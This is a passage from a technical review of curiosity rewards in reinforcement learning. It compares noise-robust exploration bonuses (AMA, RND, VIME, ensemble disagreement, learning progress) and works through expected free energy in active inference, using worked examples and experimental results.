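RND's fix, a target with no randomness, works for the single coin in the static room. The predictor soon matches the target on the only two digits it can see, and the bonus disappears. With 30 coins, though, the predictor receives a new picture at every step, so the bonus persists. *Curiosity-Critic* describes this failure in a world where some locations show random pixels. It found that when RND received those pixels as input, it produced the same kind of fixation as raw prediction error.

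The most direct repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), which Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a network with two outputs, a prediction f of the next state and an estimate Σ of how much the next state varies at random. Its bonus is

bonus = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖² − λ Σ(sₜ, aₜ)

where λ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Once the agent knows the coin and has a correct estimate of the noise, Σ is 0 in the dark room, 0.25 in the static room and 0.09 in the workshop, the same as the average squared errors. At λ = 1, all three rooms pay nothing. At λ = 0.5, the static room pays 0.125 at every step, so the agent returns to the noise. At λ = 2, the static room pays −0.25 and the workshop −0.09, which makes the dark room the best place to be. If the designer subtracts too little, the agent watches TV, and if they subtract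 too much, the dark-room problem comes back.

Even with a correct λ, the agent has to learn Σ. On its first visit to the workshop, the squared error is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 comes from not knowing the coin's bias. The agent should be rewarded for the 0.16. But if it estimates the noise from the size of its own errors, it can't yet separate the two parts. It may set Σ to 0.25, the same value as in the static room, and get no reward for learning.

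Hou and colleagues found that the separation can be slow in a simple test with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. AMA's bonus fell to zero for both, but only after about 400 steps. Until then it was larger for the random one, so an agent would have favoured it.

They also compared the three repairs in Mountain Car, a small simulation in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. They added a control that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table gives the share of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

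| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's type of encoder | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |

The agent triggers this noise itself, which is the hardest case for ICM's encoder, and ICM went from the best of the three methods to the worst. RND lost the least coverage but still visited little more than a quarter of the combinations. Two other methods, one rewarding learning progress and one rewarding disagreement between several models, each covered more than 60 per cent despite the noise.

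## Rewarding learning progress and information gain

An agent learns nothing in a dark room, because its predictions are already perfect, or in a room full of static, because they can't get any better. A reward for improvement is therefore zero in both rooms, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much noise to subtract. Improvement can mean that the agent's errors fall or that its beliefs change, and each gives a different reward.

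### Two measures of learning

Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls with experience. If E(n) is the agent's average error at some activity after n tries, then

learning progress = E(n − 1) − E(n)

Information gain compares beliefs. If the agent gives each hypothesis θ a probability p(θ) before an observation o and p(θ | o) after it, then

information gain = Σ p(θ | o) log₂ [ p(θ | o) / p(θ) ]

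which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. In the workshop, the hypotheses are the two possible coins, which start at 0.5 each. If the first toss is a 1, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. A 0 gives the same gain by symmetry. This is the reducible part of the surprisal of the first toss, and the two are always equal on average. The agent has no open question about the dark room or the static room, so the gain there is zero.

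The table follows the first three tosses in the workshop, averaged over all the ways they could fall.

| Toss | Surprisal | Learning progress it produces | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.680 bits | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| Third | 0.589 bits | 0.061 | 0.120 |

Over unlimited tosses, the learning progress adds up to 0.531 bits, the whole drop from 1 bit to 0.469. The information gain adds up to 1 bit, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely coins.

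An agent with a list of hypotheses can calculate the expected information gain of a room it has never entered. To calculate learning progress, an agent must compare at least two measurements of its error, so it has to try each activity before it can tell whether it is improving. But it needs only a record of its errors, not a list of hypotheses.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory starts with idealised agents that can consider every hypothesis. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, designed a variant of AIXI that needs no teacher to define its rewards, because its only goal is to explore its whole world. Its utility rises as its model assigns a lower probability to what it observes. The agent that had no reason to use the delusion box is of this type.

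Such an agent seeks entropy, and this amounts to seeking knowledge only if the world contains no randomness. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why by writing out the probability that the agent gives to an observation e:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the weight the agent gives to a possible environment ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that environment. If every environment is deterministic, ν(e) is always 0 or 1, so ξ(e) can only be low because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose four deterministic environments are equally likely and only one allows e. Then e has a surprisal of 2 bits, and observing it removes the agent's 2 bits of uncertainty. In a random environment, ν(e) itself can be low. Each digit in the static room has a surprisal of 1 bit but doesn't rule out any environment.

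Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore made information gain the utility. They show that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both types of agent are asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds, meaning that each eventually does as well by its own measure as an agent that knew the world from the start.

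Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. To see roughly why, suppose we add a one-way door to a sealed cell that always shows 0. The agent would give up 1 bit of information if it went through the door before visiting the workshop, so it stays out.

This caution depends on there being more to learn outside. If the agent expected to learn 0.8 bits in the cell, it would do best to finish with the workshop first and then enter the cell, because it values freedom only as a means to information and would by then have nothing left to learn outside.

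### Hooked on noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) runs small versions of these agents in a web browser, where they are placed in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting point produces random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than any other observation the agent expects. The entropy-seeking agents stop and keep watching the tile, while the agent that seeks information gain explores the maze as usual.

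Aslanides built that tile as a trap, but the ordinary maze contains a milder one, a dispenser that gives a reward at random, 75 per cent of the time. None of the three agents in the next table seeks this reward, but the dispenser is the only source of noise in the maze. The table gives the share of the maze that each agent explored in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. In the first column the agent knows the layout and is unsure only where the dispenser is, and in the second it is unsure about every tile.

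| Utility | Unsure about the dispenser | Unsure about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Minus the probability of what it observes | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Surprisal | 65.9% | 72.7% |

When only the dispenser's location was in doubt, the two entropy-seeking agents stayed on its tile once they had found it. This earned them more reward than a version of AIXI designed to maximize reward, which Aslanides could not explain. In the second column, surprisal does worst. Aslanides suggests that this is because surprisal has no upper limit, so the agent keeps seeking less and less likely events.

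Exact information gain is slow to compute. In this software, the planning time of the agent that seeks it grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Listing every possible maze is infeasible, since even a 6 by 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has 2³⁶ layouts, or about 70 billion.

### VIME and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network that predicts camera images has far too many possible settings to list. Rein Houthooft and colleagues proposed a way around this in *VIME* (2016), short for variational information maximizing exploration. The hypotheses are the possible weights of the network that predicts the next state. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs about those weights, and the size of the update is its bonus:

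total reward = task reward + η × KL( beliefs after the step ‖ beliefs before it )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and η sets how much exploration counts. The network has to be a Bayesian one, which stores a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single number for each.

Updating beliefs exactly would require averaging over all possible weights, which is intractable for any sizeable network. VIME replaces the true beliefs with a simpler distribution that has a separate bell curve for each weight. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), which uses the same simplification, notes that a single gradient step is then enough to approximate the divergence. If one weight's curve moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight adds 0.24 bits to the bonus, which is the sum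 over all the weights.

*VASE* (2019) points out that this still takes a forward and a backward pass through the network for every reward, which makes training slow. In earlier experiments, a plain surprisal bonus ran faster but performed worse. Hou and colleagues add that methods based on Bayesian networks are hard to scale to images.

The estimate is also only as accurate as the simplified beliefs. Separate curves can't represent knowing the sum of two weights without knowing either weight, and a single bell curve can't represent the belief that a coin's bias is either 0.1 or 0.9. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports an experiment that gave VIME a network with a richer distribution, which can represent some of the correlations between weights, and left the method for learning the policy unchanged. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks.

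### Disagreement among several models

Ensemble disagreement, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids explicit beliefs altogether. The agent trains several ordinary networks to predict the same thing, and its bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = Var[ f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), f₃(s, a), … ]

The networks start with different weights, so their predictions differ in situations they have rarely seen. With enough data the predictions converge, even for a random outcome, because each network learns to predict the outcome's average.

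Suppose one model predicts 0.1 in the workshop and another predicts 0.9. The variance is 0.16, which equals the part of the squared error that comes from not knowing the coin. Once both models have learned the coin, the variance falls to zero. In the static room, both models settle at 0.5, so the bonus also disappears. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so the agent can also calculate the bonus for an action it is only considering.

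The models' predictions about noise take time to converge. If each model had learned about the static room from its own ten tosses, their estimates would still have a variance of 0.025 on average, and the agent would get a small reward for watching static. After 100 tosses each, the variance would be 0.0025. The reward can also be too low, and this error can last longer. Networks with the same design and the same data can all make the same wrong prediction, in which case the agent gets no reward for correcting it.

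In the Mountain Car test by Hou and colleagues, an agent with this bonus had the highest coverage of any method when there was no noise, at 91.2 per cent. With noise, its coverage fell to 61.0 per cent, so the noise did distract it. Using more models takes more computation.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), to reward the fall in error directly. It uses two networks and works as follows:

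1. A predictor guesses the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. A second network learns what error the previous version of the predictor tended to make after a given observation and action.
3. The reward is the second network's estimate minus the current predictor's actual error.
4. Both networks update after a fixed number of steps, and the cycle starts again.

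In the static room, the old and new predictors both have a squared error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. A designer could instead save a copy of the old predictor and compare the two directly. Hou and colleagues prove that this comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something, so they train a network to estimate the expected error.

They also show that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which goes further than this result, since a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain. The analysis also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they say the method is difficult to analyse without this assumption.

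The experimental evidence for LPM is fairly good. In the test with handwritten digits, its reward for both the fixed and the random transition fell to zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the Aleatoric Mapping Agent. In the 3D maze, LPM reached an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 states with a flickering wall and 1,340 when the agent could trigger the noise itself. Hou and colleagues write that it also came first without noise, but their average of 1,347.6 over the three conditions works out to about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than the 1,276 they report for a method that rewards distance from recently visited states.

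Adding noise to Mountain Car reduced LPM's coverage only from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent, the smallest loss of the seven methods. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's results varied a lot across only five runs. LPM did best in four of the six Atari games. Noise lowered its score in Space Invaders by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had been strongest there without noise lost its entire score. LPM needs about as much computation as the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, and less than an ensemble.

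The logarithm could cause trouble in a place with no noise. If the agent learns about the dark room by Laplace's rule, its squared error after n zeros is 1/(n + 2)², so the logarithm of the error keeps falling without limit. Over the first 100 steps, the natural logarithm falls by 7.9, compared with an average of 2.8 for learning the workshop's coin. An agent rewarded for this fall would therefore get more reward in the dark room. The problem doesn't appear in the digits test, presumably because the error of a real network levels off, but a designer could prevent it by adding a small constant to the error before taking the logarithm.

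Rewarding learning progress can also drive an agent away from an activity it needs to practise. If the task changes, or the agent starts to forget it, the error rises and learning progress becomes negative. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend rewarding the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5 per cent to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task.

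Averaging matters more, however, when the reward uses absolute values. When the agent already knows the workshop's coin, the surprisal of a toss is usually 0.152 bits and occasionally 3.322. The differences between successive tosses cancel out over time, but their absolute values average 0.57 bits, and the agent would keep receiving this reward forever without learning anything. Comparing averages over blocks of 100 tosses would reduce the reward to about 0.11 bits.

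### When there is nothing left to learn

In Aslanides's maze, if the agent that seeks information gain is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, it walks at random after finding the dispenser, because every action is then worth zero. If its objective includes anything else, that determines its actions.

For a predictive agent, the natural addition is a cost for surprisal:

reward = β × information gain − surprisal

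The dark room gives 0 and the static room gives −1 on average, for any weight β. The first toss in the workshop gives 0.531β − 1, so an agent that looks one step ahead enters only if β is above 1.88. A longer planning horizon doesn't lower this threshold, because no later toss yields more information per bit of surprisal.

What happens next depends on how far one digit is ahead of the other. The last column gives the weight above which a one-step planner makes another visit.

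| Lead of one digit | Probability of the favoured coin | Expected information gain | Expected surprisal | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.680 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.030 | 0.499 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.472 | 136 |

With a weight of 2, the agent tosses the coin once and returns to the dark room with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about the coin. With a weight of 4, it stays until one digit leads by two, which leaves a 1 in 82 chance of a mistake. A larger weight makes the agent stay longer, but the weight needed to keep it there grows without limit as it becomes more certain. Once it knows the coin, a visit carries an expected surprise penalty of 0.469 bits and provides no new information, so the agent returns to the dark room at any finite weight.

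In a finite world, this kind of curiosity only delays the dark-room problem. How long depends on how much the agent thinks there is to learn. Aslanides's agent explored nearly the whole maze when it was unsure about every tile, but only about three quarters when a single discovery could resolve all its uncertainty. In Hou and colleagues' experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus gradually decayed as the agent used up the places it could reach, then jumped at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region.

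A changing world can also renew the reward. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone swaps the workshop's coin for the other one. The agent with a weight of 4 becomes less sure which coin is in the workshop while it sits in the dark, and after about seven steps it goes back to check.

Sometimes the designer wants curiosity to fade. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), the agent's probability of exploring is proportional to the information it expects to gain, so it gradually explores less and pursues reward more. This works if the agent has a task to return to, but an agent whose only other aim is to predict well will go back to the dark room.

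### Infants and intermediate surprise

Babies also seem to avoid both extremes. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened and closed repeatedly, revealing a toy with a fixed probability. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence, and recorded when the infant looked away for more than a second.

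Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely to look away from those with around 1.25 bits. The effect was small in this experiment and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was much stronger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes at a time.

These results are often mentioned alongside learning progress, but the experiment measured surprisal. An agent that watched whatever had about 1.25 bits of surprisal would not be protected from noise, since each toss in the static room has 1 bit. Kidd and colleagues suggest that very surprising events may signal something unlearnable. If so, intermediate surprise would be a rough and sometimes misleading guide to what an infant can learn. Preferring the most surprising events would be worse, as *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to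 Cognitive Capacity* points out, because it could leave children stuck on something as random as a pattern of raindrops.

### Learning progress in children and adults

In the study that inspired LPM, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 participants to guess which of two foods various monsters liked. The monsters came from four families. In three of them, the food depended on the monster's features by rules of increasing difficulty, while in the fourth it was random and so could not be learned. After 15 practice trials with each family, participants chose freely among the families for 250 trials.

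Participants who knew they would be tested at the end spent 36.9 per cent of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Those who could do as they liked spent 23.4 per cent on it and preferred the easiest family, at 33.0 per cent. Nobody had told the participants that the fourth family was random, and it was hard to distinguish from a family with a difficult rule they had not yet found. This may explain why the people trying hardest to learn spent the most time where there was nothing to learn, which at first seems the opposite of what learning progress predicts.

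The evidence for learning progress comes from models of participants' individual choices. The best-fitting models included both the proportion of correct answers and its recent change. Participants therefore seem to have used learning progress alongside a simpler measure of difficulty, which can lead learners towards noise. Those who learned most chose activities of intermediate difficulty. Even without expecting a test, 52 of 186 participants mastered all three learnable families.

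Other experiments also find a mixture of motives rather than learning progress alone. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences. People tended to stay in an environment while they were making progress, and they chose where to go next based on both expected progress and novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds who played a hiding game on a touchscreen. The children who were more interested in making progress also learned better.

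### Fruit flies in the dark

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues tested curiosity rewards against the behaviour and brain activity of fruit flies. They trained agents in a realistic simulated fly body with 20 intrinsic rewards, including ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement and a version of learning progress, and compared the agents with recordings of nine real flies. The flies walked on a floating ball in complete darkness with their heads fixed in place.

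In the flies, activity in one brain region predicted whether the next turn would be left or right, 8 to 15 seconds in advance, with 66.5 per cent accuracy. Their earlier movements alone predicted it with 60.5 per cent accuracy. Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned only one way. Of the other 11, only two matched or came close to the flies' 66.5 per cent. One was Never Give Up, a curiosity method, at 65.4 per cent.

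The other was DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), at 82.1 per cent from internal activity and 74.7 per cent from movement. Both figures are well above the flies', but their ratio is almost the same. DIAYN trains a set of distinct skills and rewards the agent when an observer could tell from its sensations which skill it is using, rather than rewarding prediction error or learning. Its skills also varied in their preference for left or right turns about as much as individual flies do. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, with strategies varying across the population.

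The experiment was a weak test of learning-driven curiosity, because the flies had nothing to see or smell and the agents were no longer learning when Kutscher and colleagues tested them. The flies kept walking and turning in the dark, but this is better evidence about how flies walk when there is nothing to explore than about whether they prefer places where they can learn.

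## Deriving curiosity from expected free energy

The curiosity rewards described so far are added to an agent's other aims. Friston and other active inference theorists claim that no separate reward is needed, because an agent that minimises surprise over a long future already has to explore now. In their models, the agent chooses plans by expected free energy, a score that combines expected information gain with how well a plan is expected to satisfy fixed preferences.

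### Surprise now and surprise later

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, made an early version of this case. They answer the dark-room problem itself as Friston did in the 2012 dialogue, and ask a further question: why would a surprise-minimising agent go looking for anything new, such as the work of an unfamiliar artist? In their account, the agent has a fixed distribution over the outcomes it wants, and it values a plan by how closely the predicted outcomes match that distribution:

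value = −KL( predicted outcomes ‖ preferred outcomes )
= entropy of predicted outcomes + expected log-preference

If the agent strongly prefers one outcome, the preference term dominates and the agent pursues that outcome. If it likes several outcomes about equally, the entropy term determines its behavior, and the agent tries to visit them all. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

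An agent with no preference between 0 and 1 would leave the dark room under this rule, because its predicted outcomes there diverge from an even split by 1 bit, while those in the static room and the workshop don't diverge at all. But the static room and the workshop score equally, so the rule rewards variety rather than learning. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* points out that an agent that seeks entropy alone may keep choosing actions with random results.

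Seth and colleagues base their reply to Sun and Firestone's challenge on learning. They argue that an agent that has to minimise its long-term prediction error must reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if leaving the dark room temporarily increases its error. They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They also regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, for example of eye movements, rather than as a testable hypothesis itself.

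Their argument works for an agent that has a preference and doesn't know how to satisfy it. Suppose an agent expects 1s nine times in ten and doesn't know which coin the workshop uses. If it spends two steps in the static room, its total surprise averages 3.47 bits. If it tries the workshop first and moves to the static room only when the toss is a 0, the average is 2.97 bits. The agent needs no curiosity bonus here, because the information is useful. It does need to plan for what it might learn, because if it had to fix both moves in advance, every combination of the two rooms would average 3.47 bits.

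A long horizon doesn't make an agent curious if it only wants accurate predictions, since it can already predict accurately in the dark room. Seth and colleagues make more progress by replacing free energy with expected free energy, which rewards information whether or not the agent has a use for it. In their view, the exploratory terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism", so they don't have to be added separately.

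### From free energy to expected free energy

For an observation o that the agent has already made, free energy is

F = E[ log₂ Q(x) − log₂ p(o, x) ]

Here x is the hidden state behind the observation, such as the coin in the workshop. Q(x) is the agent's belief about that state, p(o, x) is the joint probability of the state and the observation under its model, and E is an average over Q(x). F equals the surprise of o plus the divergence of Q(x) from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Since this divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise.

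Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the steps that lead from this quantity to a score for a plan π:

1. The observation lies in the future, so the agent averages over the states and observations that it predicts under the plan.
2. The agent's goals enter through a biased model, pref(o, x), which gives a high probability to what the agent wants.
3. The belief in the formula is the one that the agent will hold just before the observation, Q(x | π).

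The result is

G(π) = E[ log₂ Q(x | π) − log₂ pref(o, x) ]

and the agent favours plans with a low G. To separate goals from learning, split the biased model into a preference over observations and the agent's ordinary belief after an observation, so that pref(o, x) = pref(o) × Q(x | o, π). Substituting this gives the first usual form:

G(π) = −E[ log₂ Q(x | o, π) − log₂ Q(x | π) ] − E[ log₂ pref(o) ]
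= −expected information gain − expected log-preference

The expected information gain is also the entropy of the predicted observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew x. Putting that into the first form and regrouping gives the second:

G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ pref(o) ) + E[ H(o | x) ]
= risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the irreducible uncertainty in observations, the average surprisal they would still have if the hidden state were known.

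The two forms give the same number if the agent's beliefs after each observation are exactly right and its preferences concern observations. Approximate beliefs add another divergence to the sum. Some models define preferences over hidden states instead and measure risk over states. Millidge and colleagues call that version equivalent too, but the equivalence holds only if the biased model and the agent's ordinary model give the same beliefs about hidden states after each observation. For example, if a designer gives a preference of 0.9 to the coin that favours 1, which implies a preference of 0.82 for seeing a 1, the workshop scores 0.85 by the first form and 1.21 by risk over states plus ambiguity.

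### Scoring the three rooms

The table applies the first form to a single step, with an agent that doesn't know the workshop's coin. Lower scores are better.

| Preference | Dark room | Static room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 equally | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
| 0 nine times in ten | 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.21 |
| 1 nine times in ten | 3.32 | 1.74 | 1.21 |

With flat preferences, every digit adds 1 bit to the score, and the workshop's score is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469. The second form gives the same totals. The dark room has a risk of 1 and no ambiguity, the static room has no risk and an ambiguity of 1, and the workshop has no risk and an ambiguity of 0.469.

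The dark room offers no information and has no ambiguity, so in both forms its score is the surprise of a 0 under the agent's preferences. Curiosity leaves that score unchanged and improves the workshop's score by 0.531 bits in every row. The agent still starts in the dark room if it prefers to see 0s more than about 68 per cent of the time.

For the agent that expects 1s, preferences leave the choice between the static room and the workshop open, and the information it could gain about the coin makes it choose the workshop. If the coin turns out to favour 1, the workshop's score settles at 0.47 and the agent stays because it sees the 1s it prefers. But if the first toss is a 0, the score of another visit rises to 2.54, so an agent that looks only one step ahead leaves for the static room. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the coin it abandoned favours 1.

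Once the agent knows the coin, information gain is zero everywhere. With flat preferences, all three rooms then score 1, and the agent has no reason to avoid the dark room. With even a slight preference for 0s, it goes back to it.

### Derived or put in by definition?

The scores in the table cover only one step, so the agent gets credit for learning about the coin even if it will never toss it again. That credit can't come from preventing later surprise. Millidge and colleagues trace it to the third step of the derivation. Three of them wrote the reply to Sun and Firestone with one other author, and that reply cites the Millidge paper for the alternative ways to define free energy in the future.

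They argue that a natural extension of free energy would keep the belief that the agent holds after the observation, as ordinary free energy does. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[ log₂ Q(x | o, π) − log₂ pref(o, x) ]

Like ordinary free energy, the free energy of the future (FEF) is an upper bound on surprise, here the surprise the agent expects under its preferences. Expected free energy has the agent's belief from before the observation in its first term, which makes it equal to FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is "present by construction". Expected free energy also isn't an upper bound on expected surprise, because with exact beliefs it is lower than expected surprise by the expected information gain. An agent can therefore reduce its expected free energy without making its future any less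 surprising.

They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, but this depends on how the biased model includes the preferences. With the biased model used for the table, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. Flat preferences then give 1 bit in all three rooms, and the agent is indifferent to learning. If the designer instead makes the biased model treat observations and hidden states as unrelated, so that pref(o, x) = pref(o) × Q(x | π), the workshop's score rises to 1.53 bits and the agent avoids it. Under that model, even expected free energy gives 1 bit in every room, so it no longer produces curiosity. The main objection still holds under both models, because the free energy of the future never rewards learning.

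Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, defined as the divergence of the predicted future from the desired one. It contains the same information gain and turns into ordinary free energy once the observation arrives, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. However, it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, and Millidge and colleagues describe this extra term as a further source of exploration. With flat preferences, the scores are 1 in the dark room and 0 in both the static room and the workshop, which brings back the 2013 account's attraction to static.

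In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston defends expected free energy from a different starting point, systems that settle into a characteristic range of states. If the outcomes predicted under a plan have converged on that range, expected free energy is an upper bound on the plan's surprisal, meaning how improbable the plan is for a system of that kind. This doesn't contradict Millidge and colleagues, whose bound concerns the surprise of observations. They reply that the physical argument still leaves unexplained why the energy it starts from should be the agent's objective. The argument also does little to solve the dark-room problem, because a system that characteristically sits in the dark would satisfy it by staying there.

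Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, start from the divergence between what actually happens to an agent and a target distribution over its inputs and internal variables. Minimising this divergence includes seeking information if the target links inputs to hidden causes, as a good world model does, but not if it treats them as independent. Hafner and colleagues say that the information terms prevent the agent from collapsing to a trivial solution, but they offer no experiments. Curiosity follows from their objective if the designer chooses a target that contains it.

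### Planning as inference

In 2026 several papers tried to derive expected free energy from ordinary free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) keep the objective and change the agent's model. They add "epistemic priors", factors that raise the probability of three things: plans that keep many future states open, states that give clear observations, and observations that would change the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The free energy of the enlarged model then equals the expected free energy of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

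This is a real gain, since one procedure can now handle perception, learning and planning, but it doesn't answer the objection. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy. The priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is still computing, which is unusual for a prior. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) had already described expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior".

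Later papers refine the construction. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the priors as explicit entropy corrections and show that proper planning also needs a separate correction. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to more of the model's parameters. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) objects to encoding a desired result of inference as a prior, because it is not prior knowledge. It instead makes information gain a constraint that the agent must satisfy, so the drive to explore can switch off when it isn't needed.

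The priors change behaviour, whatever their status. The simplest task in Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries's experiments was a T-maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that showed which arm. A Reactivity Maze added chance. The agent could take a safe exit for a reward of 0.33 or try for one of two goals, where the right one gave a reward of 1 and the wrong one gave −1. A cue identified the right goal but then moved the agent to a random location. In DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it.

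| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Free energy with a planning correction only | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Free energy with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Expected free energy, planning for future beliefs | 100% | 94% | – |
| Expected free energy, fixed sequences of actions | 100% | 61% | – |

The figures are success rates. The planning correction stops an agent from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favour. The two methods without an exploratory term never visited the cue in the first two mazes. In the Reactivity Maze, the method that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes, because no fixed sequence can adapt to what the cue shows. For the same reason, an agent that had to choose both its moves in advance could not see the value of the workshop.

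The epistemic priors made no difference to success in DoorKey. The agent sees the key and the door as it walks around, so it learns what it needs to know without valuing information.

### When every action is equally informative

The exploratory term can also be present in the formula and have no effect on any choice. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, describes a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that this always happens in linear-Gaussian systems. In such a system, the next state and the sensor reading are linear functions of the current state plus noise, the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, and an action simply adds a push. For a sensor that measures a single position directly, the expected information gain is

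½ log₂( 1 + Σ / R )

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction of the position and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. A push changes where the agent expects to be, but it changes neither Σ nor R. Every plan therefore earns the same information, the term cancels out when the agent compares plans, and preferences decide everything.

Corva shows that a small change, letting the noise depend on the position x, restores the effect. Suppose that Σ is 2 and R = 1 + x². If the agent stays at 0, R is 1 and it expects 0.79 bits of information. If it moves to 2, R is 5 and it expects 0.24 bits. With R fixed at 1, it would expect 0.79 bits in both places. The proof assumes that the agent calculates the noise at its predicted position and that the sensor meets some mild conditions.

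Many real sensors behave like this. People walk closer to a sign to read it and switch on a light before searching a room. Control engineers have long studied this situation as dual control, in which an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. A designer who assumes constant noise for convenience removes this reason to explore, even though the objective still contains the exploratory term.

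### Simulations with noise

Expected free energy should protect an agent from the noisy TV, because noise raises ambiguity and carries no information about hidden states. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) tested this in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, using a simulated duck that saw tiny images of a maze. They trained 360 agents of each of six types. One type had no intrinsic reward, and another was rewarded for varied actions. Two had curiosity rewards, one for prediction error and the other, called hidden-state curiosity, for information gain about the hidden state. The last two each combined one of these curiosity rewards with the reward for varied actions.

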